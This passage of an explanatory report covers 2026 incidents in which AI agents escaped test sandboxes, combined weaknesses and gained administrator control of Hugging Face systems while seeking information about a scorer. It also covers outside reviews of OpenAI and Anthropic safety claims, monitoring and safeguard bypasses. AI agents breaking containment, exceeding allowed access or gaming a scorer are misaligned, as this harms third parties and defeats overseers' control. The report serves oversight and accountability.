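On one reading, these incidents support the compounding view. No single weakness in the package service would have exposed Hugging Face, but hundreds of agents combined several over a period of days, and each discovery gave the other agents a new starting point. OpenAI warns that agents can join weaknesses into routes that nobody would notice by checking each one separately. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, calls the attack a textbook case of losing control of AI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

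The other reading is that the companies ran dangerous tests badly. They asked models to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks, removed the usual safeguards and left routes to the internet open. An expert named Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not invented a wholly new way of hacking, and that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". The known damage was also modest compared with what human criminals do with similar access. At Hugging Face, for example, agents changed one private collection of source code and proposed an alteration to it, but the proposal was closed before it reached any live product.

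These explanations can both be right, since poor test conditions made the first openings easier to find and cooperation made them more harmful. The removal of safeguards also does not fully excuse the failures. Transformer notes that AI companies run models internally without these protections, and that AISI has found ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards.

The agents wanted information about a scorer, and that aim limited the damage more than any permission or budget did. They had administrator control of Hugging Face's systems and could probably have deleted or altered far more than they did, so the modest damage doesn't show that any safeguard capped it.

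Any estimate from these cases is also biased, because companies publish investigations of sandboxes that failed and seldom count the runs in which the sandbox held. Anthropic's search of 481 million logs is a rare exception, while METR's catalogue of 44 incidents gives no comparable total. Companies can also undercount failures. Anthropic's first search missed a case, and OpenAI's list kept growing as its staff went back through old records. A company that never looks for failures will have none to report, so the number of disclosures is a poor way to compare companies.

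### What could outsiders check?

METR and Redwood sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

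OpenAI set the scope and could remove any information that was not already public. It excluded the incidents during training, the later break-in to its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The part of the record that looks worst for OpenAI, the response to the warnings in May and June, therefore comes almost entirely from the company's own account.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and blamed OpenAI, not the researchers. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes, if necessary by law. METR praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while the company's own investigation was still going on, and METR stands by its conclusions. It also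 admits that some of its drafting and editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from doing the same.

### Do safeguards keep pace with capability?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds. If a model were severely misaligned, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. The argument therefore relies less on safeguards for severe misalignment, where they would matter most, than for milder kinds.

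Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the company's report. Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

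An assurance of this kind stops being valid as models improve. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the product of three factors, which are the chance that a model tries to cause one, the chance that it is able to, and the chance that the safeguards miss it. If the chance that it is able to is 1%, the total is at most 1%, even when the other two factors are poorly known. If better models raise that chance to 50%, the total becomes 50 times as high unless another factor falls, and the company would have to show that it has. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts concern those other two factors.

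Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much better access, including extensive data that Anthropic has not made public. It concerns a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

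OpenAI now ties some safeguards to capability. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of its reasoning whenever it uses tools in training or tests. For OpenAI's Astra-class models, which may have dangerous hacking abilities, the rule covers all tool use.

The company has also slowed down to improve its safeguards. In late August, its largest planned training run was on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its safeguards. It reported significant costs and delays to its research. But according to Axios, researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.
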